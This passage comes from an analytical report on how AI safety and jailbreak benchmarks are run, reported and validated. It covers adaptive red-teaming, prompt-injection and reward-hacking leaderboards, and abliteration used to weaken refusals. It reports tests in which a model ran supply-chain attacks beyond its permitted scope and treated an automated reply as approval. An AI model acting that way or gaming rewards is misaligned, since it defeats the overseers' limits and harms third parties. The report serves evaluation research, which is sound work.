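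Like HarmBench, FAR.AI's test doesn't check whether harmful instructions would work. A response must be specific and relevant to count as a success, but its steps may be wrong. Timm and colleagues argue that the models differ too much for this to change the overall comparison. They are probably right about how the models rank, but the number of jailbreaks doesn't show how much the responses would help an attacker.

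### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, which are more expensive to run. Tests that include them often give much worse results. In a preliminary experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used software to improve its prompts repeatedly, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked well on one system were often less effective on others, so a fixed list of attacks could easily favour one model by accident.

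The UK's AI Security Institute runs private tests with skilled attackers who have more time. According to Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's testers had broken every leading system they had tried. Getting help with biological misuse took them about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

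A tester who stops after one hour will find no vulnerability in a model that takes seven hours to break. A tester who continues until an attack works will find both that model and an easier one vulnerable, and may miss a large improvement unless the report includes how long each attack took. The success rate also depends heavily on topic here, because the same model would look much safer when tested on a corpus mostly about biology than on a corpus about ordinary crime.

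Davies also found only a weak relationship between a model's scores on capability benchmarks and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 in absolute value). This is consistent with Desai and colleagues' finding that, on public tests, refusal scores tracked capability less closely than other safety scores did. A public benchmark that mostly tracks general ability would therefore be a poor substitute for this kind of private testing.

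The success rate in the largest exercise of this kind depends on what one counts. The security company Gray Swan (2025) and the AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models for prizes over about a month. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou's talk about Gray Swan's contests, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives an attack success rate of 100%, which must be based on something other than single attempts.

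Zou argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. The contest results support this when the concern is persistent attackers. But participants earned money for finding failures, so the results can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Zou also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells security testing.

MLCommons has tried to combine both kinds of result in one measure. Its *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a "Resilience Gap" as the difference between a system's ordinary safety score and its score when tested again with publicly known jailbreaks. The gap is a good way to isolate the effect of an attack on one system, but a buyer choosing between systems needs both original scores, because a less safe system can have a smaller gap. A system that gives bad answers 1% of the time without attacks and 11% with them has a gap of ten points.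 One that goes from 40% to 45% has a gap of only five points, though it is much less safe in both conditions.

### Two rankings, different models

Gray Swan's public tracker seems at first to show clearly that private testers reach opposite conclusions on different tests. The tracker launched in December with 17 benchmarks (Gray Swan, 2026). One measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Another measures *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task.

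Google has models near the top of the prompt injection ranking and near the bottom of the reward hacking ranking. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that attackers allowed up to 15 attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, the best results for prompt injection. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8%, one of the worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cites the figures as evidence that a model's performance can vary significantly with the type of test.

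These figures don't support that conclusion, even though it may be true, because they come from different Google models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation and a different product line than Gemini 4 Argon, so the difference could come from the test, the model or both. Anthropic's models did well on both tests, which is weak evidence against the conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had reward-hacking rates of 4.1%, and Anthropic's models were close behind Google's on prompt injection.

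The reward-hacking rates are also less precise than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% on 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so Gray Swan probably ran each scenario many times. Those repetitions show how consistently the model behaves in the same 25 situations, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a new one.

Even a true reversal would not show that either test was invalid, since obeying a stranger's hidden instruction and cheating on a task are different failures. Comparing a public test of prompt injection with a private one would be a much better way to find out whether public and private tests agree.

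Version names are unclear even within the reward-hacking results. Gray Swan says five models had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, and its list includes "GPT6-Astra" but not GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica says GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Gray Swan may have updated its results, or one account may contain a mistake. Anyone matching these results with a public benchmark would first have to find out which model produced each number.

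### Who pays and who chooses

The organisations that publish these results have commercial or professional ties to the companies they test. Gray Swan, for example, does private evaluations for AI developers. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed twelve of the tracker's benchmarks with NVIDIA, which also makes models that the tracker covers. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have benefited on prompt injection, where attackers compromised its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, the worst result. It would still be better if companies didn't help design tests for their own products.

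AILuminate had a different selection problem. For its first results, MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, and let the project's sponsors choose whether to be included, so a sponsor that expected a bad grade could have stayed out. Ghosh's co-authors also include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Their knowledge was probably useful, but outsiders can't inspect the official prompts or the exact judge to check whether they favour anyone.

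Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and is one of Timm's co-authors, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers. Before releasing the leaderboard, FAR.AI sent the full report to the companies for factual corrections. It also withheld details of successful jailbreaks from the public, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that it held some attacks back altogether. Withholding this material is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it prevents most readers from repeating the test. FAR.AI offers the full report to governments, developers and established security researchers.

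Much private testing is never made public. Gleave and his co-authors complain that confidentiality agreements suppress reports of vulnerabilities and that developers have an incentive to play down the severity of findings. Developers may therefore be more willing to release a reassuring result than an embarrassing one. Independent testers have the opposite incentive, because a dramatic failure attracts attention and customers. Any correlation between public scores and published private results would therefore be based on a sample shaped by both incentives.

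## What to report about the prompts and the model version

Readers can compare a public score with a private result only if they know which prompts and model version produced each one. Three reviews suggest that published tests often leave out much of this information.

Bean and colleagues started from papers at six leading conferences whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A language model and then 29 experts narrowed 2,189 papers to the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17.1% chose at least some of their items at random from a defined set of tasks. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies published themselves, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, the category closest to safety. The percentages are also approximate,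 because when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked only at safety benchmarks, in a broad sense that includes bias and privacy. They searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, then read the benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new practices, at about 160, and continued to 210. Of the 210, 81% tested only predefined risks with predefined prompts, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 34% documented which risks they left out. This method works well for finding the range of practices but poorly for measuring how common each one is, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

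In the third review, Kaur examined nine documents from the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. She found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, which appears to be Claude 2's four failures on 328 prompts. She calls the review preliminary and does not explain how she chose the documents, so it can't show how developers report results today. At least one newer document, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, gives both the number of serious incidents in a simulation and the number of tasks.

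### The system behind the score

A company can train a model to refuse more requests, rewrite its system prompt, or add tools and filters without changing the product's name. Any of these changes can alter the result of a safety test. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact service address and access date, a checksum of the weights where possible, and the full text of the system prompt, instead of a label such as "GPT-4".

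The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a good example in September 2026, when it published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the main results. GPT-6 Astra had permission to attack only part of a simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply chain attack outside that part, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

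AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, so 29.2% is not a failure rate for the released product. If the filters stopped a hypothetical 95% of these attacks, the product's rate in the same simulation would be about 1.5%, but Help Net Security reports no result with the filters on. AISI's one-line summary mentions the simulations but not that the filters were off, so someone who read only that line could easily mistake the result for a finding about the product.

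In its account of an earlier cyber test, AISI explains that it disables filters to find out what a model can do, and acknowledges that the public uses the model under different conditions. The result is useful to anyone who worries that the filters will fail or that an attacker will get past them. A buyer who wants to know how the product behaves needs a test with the filters on, which has a different estimand.

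The instructions and the simulated people also affected the result. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. The model often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A "no" from a person might have prevented some of the attacks. In an earlier AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible cause of the agents' unsanctioned actions. A report that names the model but omits the instructions therefore leaves out a possible cause of the outcome.

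OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI says its alignment evaluations show that, overall, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If Sol had the same number of tasks, the rates are about 0.06% for Astra and 0.13% for Sol.

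These results don't contradict AISI's. A model could cause fewer problems across tens of thousands of varied tasks and still attack more often when a task makes an attack tempting. The two tests also probably differed in their tools, instructions and safeguards, so researchers would have to change one condition at a time to attribute the reversal to the missing filters or any other single cause.

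AISI published a much longer list of conditions for a test it reported in December, in which models had to take control of part of a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI disclosed that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, and that one Windows security feature was off. A mistake in the network's router had also given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An organisation can use this list to compare its own network with the test.

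The time limit is also a test condition. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in more than half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. The two versions would then have looked very different, although both succeed with enough time.

### The best of ten versions

A developer usually trains and tests several versions of a model before releasing one. If it chooses the version with the best safety score and then publishes that score, the score will tend to be too good.

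Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and gives each its own random sample of 400 prompts. A version will fail on 20 prompts on average, but this count will typically vary by four or five through chance. The lowest of the ten counts will average about 13.6, a failure rate of 3.4%. A single version has less than a 4% chance of a measured failure rate of 3% or lower, but the chance that at least one of the ten gets such a result is about 30%.

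If a private tester then runs the chosen version on fresh prompts of the same kind, the version's expected failure rate goes back to 5%. Selection alone would explain the gap between the two results, but someone comparing them might conclude that the private prompts were harder or that the developer had trained on the public ones.

The effect is smaller when all the versions answer the same prompts, because an easy sample helps all of them. If the chance errors in any two versions' scores correlate at 0.5, the expected best score is about 3.9%. A larger test also reduces the effect. With 4,000 prompts for each version, the expected best score is about 4.5%. When some versions really are safer, the version with the best score will tend to be one of them, but its score will still usually overstate how safe it is.

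The simplest remedy is to choose the version with one set of prompts and measure it with a fresh set. If the developer has no fresh prompts, it should publish the scores of all the versions and the rule it used to choose one, so that readers can estimate how much of the chosen version's advantage is luck. Independent testers can make the opposite mistake by trying several sets of attacks and reporting only the most successful.

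When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking on the vote-based leaderboard LMArena. That ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Meta's announcement described the version as experimental, but LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of that analysis and said that it welcomed submissions from all developers.

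The advertised ranking came from a different version than the one people got, and Meta could have chosen the ranked version because it scored well by chance. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but a safety leaderboard that allowed many private entries and published only the best would have both problems.

### A reporting list

The table lists what a report should contain, with an invented test of a bank's chatbot as an example.

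| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Twelve fraud investigators wrote 4,000 requests, based on closed cases |
| Sampling | The tester drew 300 direct requests and 300 multi-turn scenarios at random |
| Mix | All fraud, all in English; half direct requests, half scenarios |
| Selection history | The writers saw no model's answers; two reviewers removed 41 harmless requests before the draw |
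| Exposure | Nobody has published the prompts; the developer received 50 of them during a trial in May |
| Judge | Named model with full instructions; error rates from 400 hand-labelled responses |
| Results by type of prompt | 6 failures on 300 direct requests, 45 on 300 scenarios |
| Versions tested | Four snapshots, with results for each |
| Selection rule | The developer chose the snapshot with the fewest failures on other prompts, then ran this test once |
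| Settings | Full system prompt; temperature 1; no tools; up to ten turns; one conversation per prompt |
| Safeguards | Input filter on; account suspension off |
| Dates | Test on 3–5 June; release on 20 June, with a new output filter |

The last row shows why a report needs both dates. In this example, the developer added a filter after the test, so the result doesn't describe the product customers use, even though the snapshot is the same.

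Readers need the results for each type of prompt to recalculate the score for their own mix of prompts. The chatbot in the example fails on 8.5% of the prompts overall, but on 2% of direct requests and 15% of scenarios. If 95% of the fraud requests that the bank receives are direct and the rest are scenarios, the expected failure rate on these requests is about 2.7%.

Yu and colleagues give a real example, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the shares of different requests in WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of prompts about hate and 19.4% of prompts about sexual content, about four times as many. But sexual content was also about 42 times as common in WildChat. Multiplying the two gives roughly 7 unrefused hate requests and 1,150 unrefused sexual ones per 100,000 queries, a difference of nearly 170 times. (Their summary table mixes up the figures for sexual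 content and violence, but the full results are consistent with this calculation.)

These estimates are rough, because WildChat users are not typical of all users and the model may respond differently to their requests than to benchmark prompts. The model also should not necessarily refuse a request just because it is sexual. But readers can replace the WildChat shares with better ones if the report gives results by category.

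The selection history should include the attacks that testers discarded. A corpus of 500 successful attacks could come from 600 attempts or 60,000, and the attacked model is probably much safer in the second case. Testers should also record which model each attack first broke, so readers can tell which developers the selection may have favoured or harmed.

Prompts can be exposed to a developer even if they aren't public. The developer may have received them through its online service, trained on them, or trained on other prompts written to the same instructions. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added to it six days later to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. A test built after training can show whether good behaviour extends beyond the training examples, which is much harder to show with a test that influenced the training.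 Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) report in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that a 2025 transparency index found no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies for *EvalSafetyGap* and tried to record each attack result with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. When such details were missing, they left out the number and kept only a narrower claim. Buyers and regulators could do the same when a report omits these details. For example, a 3% attack success rate reported without the number of attempts still shows that some attacks worked, but it can't show that the model is safer than one with a rate of 6%.

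### How existing standards compare

Kaur's template has 22 fields and is strongest on statistics. It includes fields for the exact counts, the unit of analysis, an upper bound on the failure rate, and how often the same procedure breaks a model known to be unsafe. It also covers how far the prompts are from each kind of real use. But it has no fields for the model version, system prompt, safeguards, judge, or how testers selected the prompts. A developer could therefore fill in every field for an unfiltered version that it never released.

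Developers already have the counts needed for the template but little of the rest, although Kaur says they have all the data. To fill in every field, they would have to attack a reference model, reword the prompts and test new kinds of attack. If a template doesn't separate the facts developers already have from the experiments they still have to run, developers have an excuse to leave out both.

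Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the material needed to check it. For the claim that a model refuses 94% of HarmBench's harmful prompts, they would require the prompts, the judge's procedure, the scoring rules and an identifier for the model version. Authors would also have to describe the uncertainty from changes to the model between test and release. The proposal covers the model version better than Kaur's template but requires less statistical detail. It applies only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so a developer could avoid it by publishing its claims in a system card.

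BenchmarkCards is a template for describing a benchmark, including its aims, data, methods and limitations. It would help with the list's items about prompts, but a description of a benchmark can't include which model version someone later tested. STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, comes closer to covering the items about the model version, because it calls for developers to identify the version they tested and its safeguards. Much of it could apply equally well to tests of refusal.

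Government guidance is less specific. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools but leaves most of the detail to them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes how developers can meet that duty, mainly by sending a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so a buyer who wants to compare a private result with a benchmark score may lack the necessary details.

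None of these documents covers the whole list. A tester could cover most of it by combining STREAM's approach to model versions with Kaur's counts and adding the prompts' selection history and exposure. Those two additions matter most for private corpora, because outsiders can't examine the prompts.

### Describing a private corpus

A tester can publish nearly everything in the reporting list without revealing any prompts. The exceptions are some details of the attack methods and the judge's instructions, which might describe the harmful content the judge should look for. Attackers usually gain little from knowing the number of prompts of each type, their length and language, who wrote them and when, and how many came from earlier successful attacks.

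Testers can also run comparisons in private and publish the results. Kaur measured how similar AdvBench and HarmBench are to ordinary user queries. The owner of a private corpus could measure its similarity to the same benchmarks and publish only the averages. The owner could also run a public benchmark and the private test on the same model version, under the same conditions and with the same judge, and publish both results. If a few testers did this for models from many developers, they would produce much of the missing evidence about whether the two kinds of test agree.

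A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. It can show whether a set of prompts has changed, because changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a tester publishes the hash in spring and again in autumn, outsiders can see whether both tests used the same file. They can learn practically nothing about the prompts from the hash, provided that the tester adds random text to the file so that nobody can check guesses against it. A matching hash doesn't show that the prompts are good or that the developer hasn't seen them.

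Someone other than the tester has to read at least some of the prompts to judge their quality. A random sample is much more informative than examples the tester picks, because the tester could pick the best ones, which wouldn't show how common bad prompts are. If outside reviewers read 50 randomly chosen prompts and find no bad ones, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad prompts in the corpus is about 6%. If they find five, the share is probably between 3% and 22%.

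Publishing even a sample of the prompts could help attackers, but the risk depends on the prompt. Testers should not publish working jailbreaks for biological weapons, but many prompts are much less dangerous. A criminal would learn nothing new from a plain request for a phishing email, for example. Testers can also wait to publish an attack until developers have fixed the weakness, though it may still work on other companies' models or on open models that nobody can patch. Detailed statistics are risky too. If a report shows that encoded text defeats one model's safeguards on nuclear requests 90% of the time, an attacker knows which method to try first. The public version could give results for broad types of attack, and testers could share the finer breakdown only with the developer and outside reviewers.

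Contamination is a more common problem, because developers may train, even by accident, on anything a tester publishes. A tester can limit the damage by removing published prompts from the corpus. Removing 50 prompts from a corpus of 1,000 shrinks the test by 5%. Developers could still learn the style of the remaining prompts from the published sample, so a tester who publishes a sample every year will also need to write new prompts in new styles. That is expensive, so for a small corpus it may be better to let a few outsiders read the prompts in confidence instead.

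Vishwarupe and colleagues base their proposal on this option. Authors would publish their prompts, code and scoring rules unless doing so created a real risk. If it did, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary of the methods and results, with reasons for anything they left out. If they could do neither, they could mention the result but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

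That last rule applies even to testers who have a good reason for secrecy, such as those who handle the most dangerous material. A reader who can't check a result, and knows of no independent party who has, has only the tester's word for it. A government body might still act on its own secret results, because it knows how it produced them. Others should give those results less weight unless they have a separate reason to trust the body.

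Confidential review is hard to staff because reviewers need expertise, secure facilities and independence from the developer, and few people have all three. Their published account may also contain too little information to be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside a developer, describes disclosure options from publishing nothing to regular detailed reports. It warns that minimal disclosure could create a false sense of security if people took the developer's participation as evidence that its practices were adequate.

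A useful public statement from a reviewer would include what the reviewer was allowed to see, how many prompts they read and how they chose them, which model version they checked, and what they found wrong. For example, a reviewer could write that she read 50 randomly chosen prompts out of 1,000, judged four harmless, and confirmed that the tested system had the same filters as the released product. A buyer would learn far more from that statement than from a system card with only a note that outside experts tested the model, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

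## How to validate a safety benchmark

A complete report describes how a tester got a score. Validation means checking whether that score supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Three papers from 2025 give guidance on how to do this, each from a different starting point.

### Starting from the concept or from the claim

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the properties people want to measure in AI systems are abstract and disputed, like democracy or ideology, and that AI researchers should learn from how social scientists measure such things. The tester first narrows the broad concept to an explicit definition, and only then builds the prompts and scoring rules. Separating these stages lets people who know the subject, but not machine learning, debate the definition before the tester turns it into code. Chouldechova and colleagues based their four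 levels on the same scheme.

Wallach and colleagues then list seven kinds of evidence about a test. Four show whether the test looks reasonable, covers the concept, agrees with tests of similar concepts, and differs from tests of other concepts. The other three show whether its results confirm what researchers already know, whether they predict related events, and how using them affects people.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) begin validation with the claim that a benchmark score is meant to support. They distinguish a *criterion*, which a tester can observe directly, from a *construct*, which the tester can only infer. The claim that a model refuses 95% of requests like those in the test concerns a criterion, so it mainly requires evidence that the test covers such requests well and that the result holds in other settings. The claim that the same score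 predicts how long an expert will take to break the model concerns a different criterion and requires evidence that the score predicts that time. The claim that the model is "safe" concerns a construct and requires every kind of evidence.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same benchmark. If a test of vaguely defined "refusal" reliably predicted how long experts take to break a model, Salaudeen and colleagues would let a buyer use it for that purpose. For Wallach and colleagues, prediction is only one of the seven kinds of evidence, and it is hard to know what a test measures without an explicit definition. Salaudeen and colleagues' position is more useful to a buyer while the prediction holds. But the prediction may fail if developers train on the prompts or attackers change their methods, and a buyer who doesn't know what the test measures will have trouble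 foreseeing when that will happen.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the property, measure nothing else, sample the tasks representatively, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. These eight recommendations are more practical than what the other two papers offer, especially on contamination and uncertainty. But the paper's checklists don't include running the benchmark on a model known to be unsafe or checking its scores against later events. In their review, 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks came with evidence of validity, but for some this was only the builders' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better.

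Combining the three papers, and adding those two tests, gives a procedure with ten steps:

| Step | Result that would count against the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its use | Nobody would act differently after a good score than after a bad one |
| 2. Define the concept | Experts who apply the definition to the same responses often disagree |
| 3. Justify the prompts | A common kind of request is missing, or fresh prompts give clearly different rates |
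| 4. Check the judge against experts | The judge misses severe failures, or its errors change the order of the models |
| 5. Test reliability | Repeating the test changes scores by as much as the models differ |
| 6. Test dimensions | The claim is about one property, but several scores predict the answers much better than one |
| 7. Seek convergent and discriminant evidence | Scores agree better with tests of general ability or over-refusal than with tests of the same concept |
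| 8. Test weakened models | A model without its safeguards scores about as well as the original |
| 9. Predict later independent findings | Scores predict no better than a simple guess, such as one based on who developed the model |
| 10. Repeat as models change | The prompts no longer separate the models, or the judge makes new mistakes |

A bad result at one step doesn't always condemn the benchmark. Often the tester can narrow the claim or fix the judge.

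### The claim, the definition and the prompts

Many safety scores have no clear use. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) interviewed people who develop safety benchmarks. One participant said it was generally unclear what a good or bad score should lead to, except that a company could say its product was fine. Participants from industry disagreed, saying their companies need safety tests to make important decisions.

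A bank choosing a chatbot could state how it will use a safety benchmark: "We will reject any chatbot that gives useful help on more than 5% of first requests for fraud, and pay experts to attack the rest." *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing where possible. It gives no universal threshold, because the right standard depends on how severe the errors are, whom they affect and whether anyone can reverse them. The bank could reject a chatbot on fairly weak evidence, since it can buy another one, but it should require much stronger evidence before connecting one to customers' accounts.

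Defining the concept takes more than a sentence. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness".

Wallach and colleagues give an example of a fuller definition, for text that demeans social groups. They break it into countable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases. A colleague might then notice that the list omits slurs, and disabled people might add being called "inspirational". The bank could ask its fraud investigators to define "useful help" in the same way, for example by deciding whether a general explanation of how a scam works should count.

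The prompts should then come from a population that fits the claim. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from whatever datasets were easy to get, and another 27% took some that way. The bank could draw its prompts at random from closed fraud cases and ask investigators what is missing. It could also write a second set from newer cases and test the same chatbots on both. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the first set does not represent current fraud well.

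### Checking the judge and repeating the test

To check the judge, experts should label a random sample of every model's responses, including those the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts. If the experts find 100 harmful responses and the judge missed ten of them, its true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%. If the experts often disagree with each other, the problem may be the definition of a harmful response.

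Severe failures need a separate check, because a judge can rank models correctly and still underrate the worst responses. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found this in *When No Benchmark Exists*, while developing a tool for organisations whose language or sector has no safety benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency. In their tool, one model (the "auditor") holds a short conversation with the target model, and another acts as judge. Of the cases that GPT-5 had rated serious or critical, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or harmless, compared with about 10% for two larger judges and 4% for GPT-5 itself when it judged again. These figures show only how well the smaller judges agree with a stronger model, because GPT-5 is not a human expert.

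A benchmark's reliability is easy to overestimate. Gautam and colleagues ran each test ten times and concluded that ten runs give a stable score. For ordinary models, a single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. But those nine runs are among the ten, so the two averages would be close even if scores varied widely between runs.

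However, the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by 9 is about 0.9. The small gap would therefore appear however unstable the tool was. If the runs are independent, the ten-run average is typically off by nearly three points, so a difference of less than about ten points between two such models could be chance.

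Repeated runs reuse the same prompts, so the tester should also compare scores on random halves of the prompts. If the benchmark is meant to measure a single property, the tester can apply item response theory to the same responses to check whether they reflect several dimensions.

### Agreement with other tests

A tester looking for convergent and discriminant evidence should predict which tests will agree before seeing any correlations, because it is too easy to explain any pattern afterwards. Wang and colleagues wrote down what each benchmark was meant to test before comparing the scores. But nobody independently dated their notes, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory. Publishing a dated plan first would avoid these problems.

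The comparison tests may be invalid too. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way, which is why they compared each suspect benchmark with a group of others instead of just one.

Discriminant evidence usually takes more models than convergent evidence. With 19 models, for example, Wang and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between a safety score and success on customer-service tasks only if it was about 0.62 or stronger. A tester who observed a correlation of exactly zero would need about 44 independent models to rule out a true correlation above 0.3.

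### Models with weakened safeguards

A tester can check whether a change in safety causes a change in the score by weakening a model's safeguards and running the benchmark again. Correlations can't show this. The experiment is close to a direct test of the definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues propose, and it supplies the positive control that Kaur found missing from red-team reports.

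Gautam and colleagues used *abliteration* to weaken refusal in three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. This method finds the pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusal and removes it, and is meant to leave the model's other abilities intact. They ran each original and weakened version ten times. With their largest local judge and auditor, a randomly chosen run of the original scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the weakened version at least 98% of the time. With other adequate combinations of judge and auditor, the figure was at least 89%.

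This is good evidence that the tool detects when a model stops refusing, but the test is easy to pass. A tool that can detect such a large difference may still miss smaller ones. The experiment also used only eight scenarios, and the targets, auditors and judges all came from the same family of models. Gautam and colleagues say that the experiment tests differences in refusal, not every kind of unsafe behaviour.

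A harder version would weaken the safeguards in steps and check that the score falls at each one. Another would remove the safeguards against only one hazard, such as cybercrime, and check whether the cybercrime score falls while the others stay much the same. The tester should also make changes unrelated to safety, such as training a model to write longer answers. If that lowers the score as much as weakening the safeguards does, the benchmark is partly measuring length. Gautam and colleagues suggest checking their own procedure in a similar way, by testing whether it rejects deliberately useless scoring tools.

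They also found that a stronger attacker can make a test worse at distinguishing models. With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the ordinary models scored so badly that the differences between them almost disappeared. A private red team that breaks every model can't distinguish them either, unless it records how long each attack took.

### Later findings and new models

Predicting later findings comes closest to what most users want from a benchmark. A tester could publish scores for 30 models in January, have independent experts attack the same versions over the next six months, and check whether the scores predicted how long the experts took to break each model. The experts should spend equal effort on every model and not see the scores. Counting publicly reported jailbreaks instead would make popular models look worse, because more people attack them.

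The prediction should also beat a simple alternative. Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations, rather than a benchmark, to predict rates of misbehaviour. They report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model release. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so repeating the previous model's rates would probably also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. This comparison is more informative than the correlation because it shows where the simulation helped.

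A validated benchmark can stop being valid for new models. They may pass every prompt, recognise the published ones, or answer in a style that the judge scores wrongly. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some items hidden. The tester can also keep a few older open models unchanged and retest them whenever the prompts or judge change. Because these models stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the benchmark.

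### A matched study

The same principles apply to a direct comparison of public and private tests, which nobody appears to have published. Such a study could use 50 models from at least 20 developers. An independent body, such as a government institute, would hold the private prompts and run every test. It could run open models on its own machines. For closed models, it would need each developer to agree not to change the system during the study or keep the prompts.

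Comparing an existing public benchmark with an existing private corpus would mix the effect of secrecy with differences in content. To separate them, the study could use three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | What they add |
|---|---|
| Published benchmark prompts | The score that buyers usually see |
| New secret prompts, written to the benchmark's instructions | A gap from the published set suggests that developers trained on it |
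| Private red-team prompts | A gap from the new secret set reflects different content or attacks |

The public and private prompt sets would cover the same four hazards, for example fraud, cybercrime, weapons and harassment, with the same number of tries per request. The private prompts should be a random sample of everything the red team tried, including failed attacks, so that they don't favour particular models.

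Every response would get two scores. One could come from a language model given written criteria, and the other from trained people who complete a checklist specific to each request without knowing the source of the prompt. The body should also decide in advance how to treat unusable responses. When Wang and colleagues ran InjecAgent, the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, so they calculated each score twice, counting the unusable outputs first as safe and then as successful attacks.

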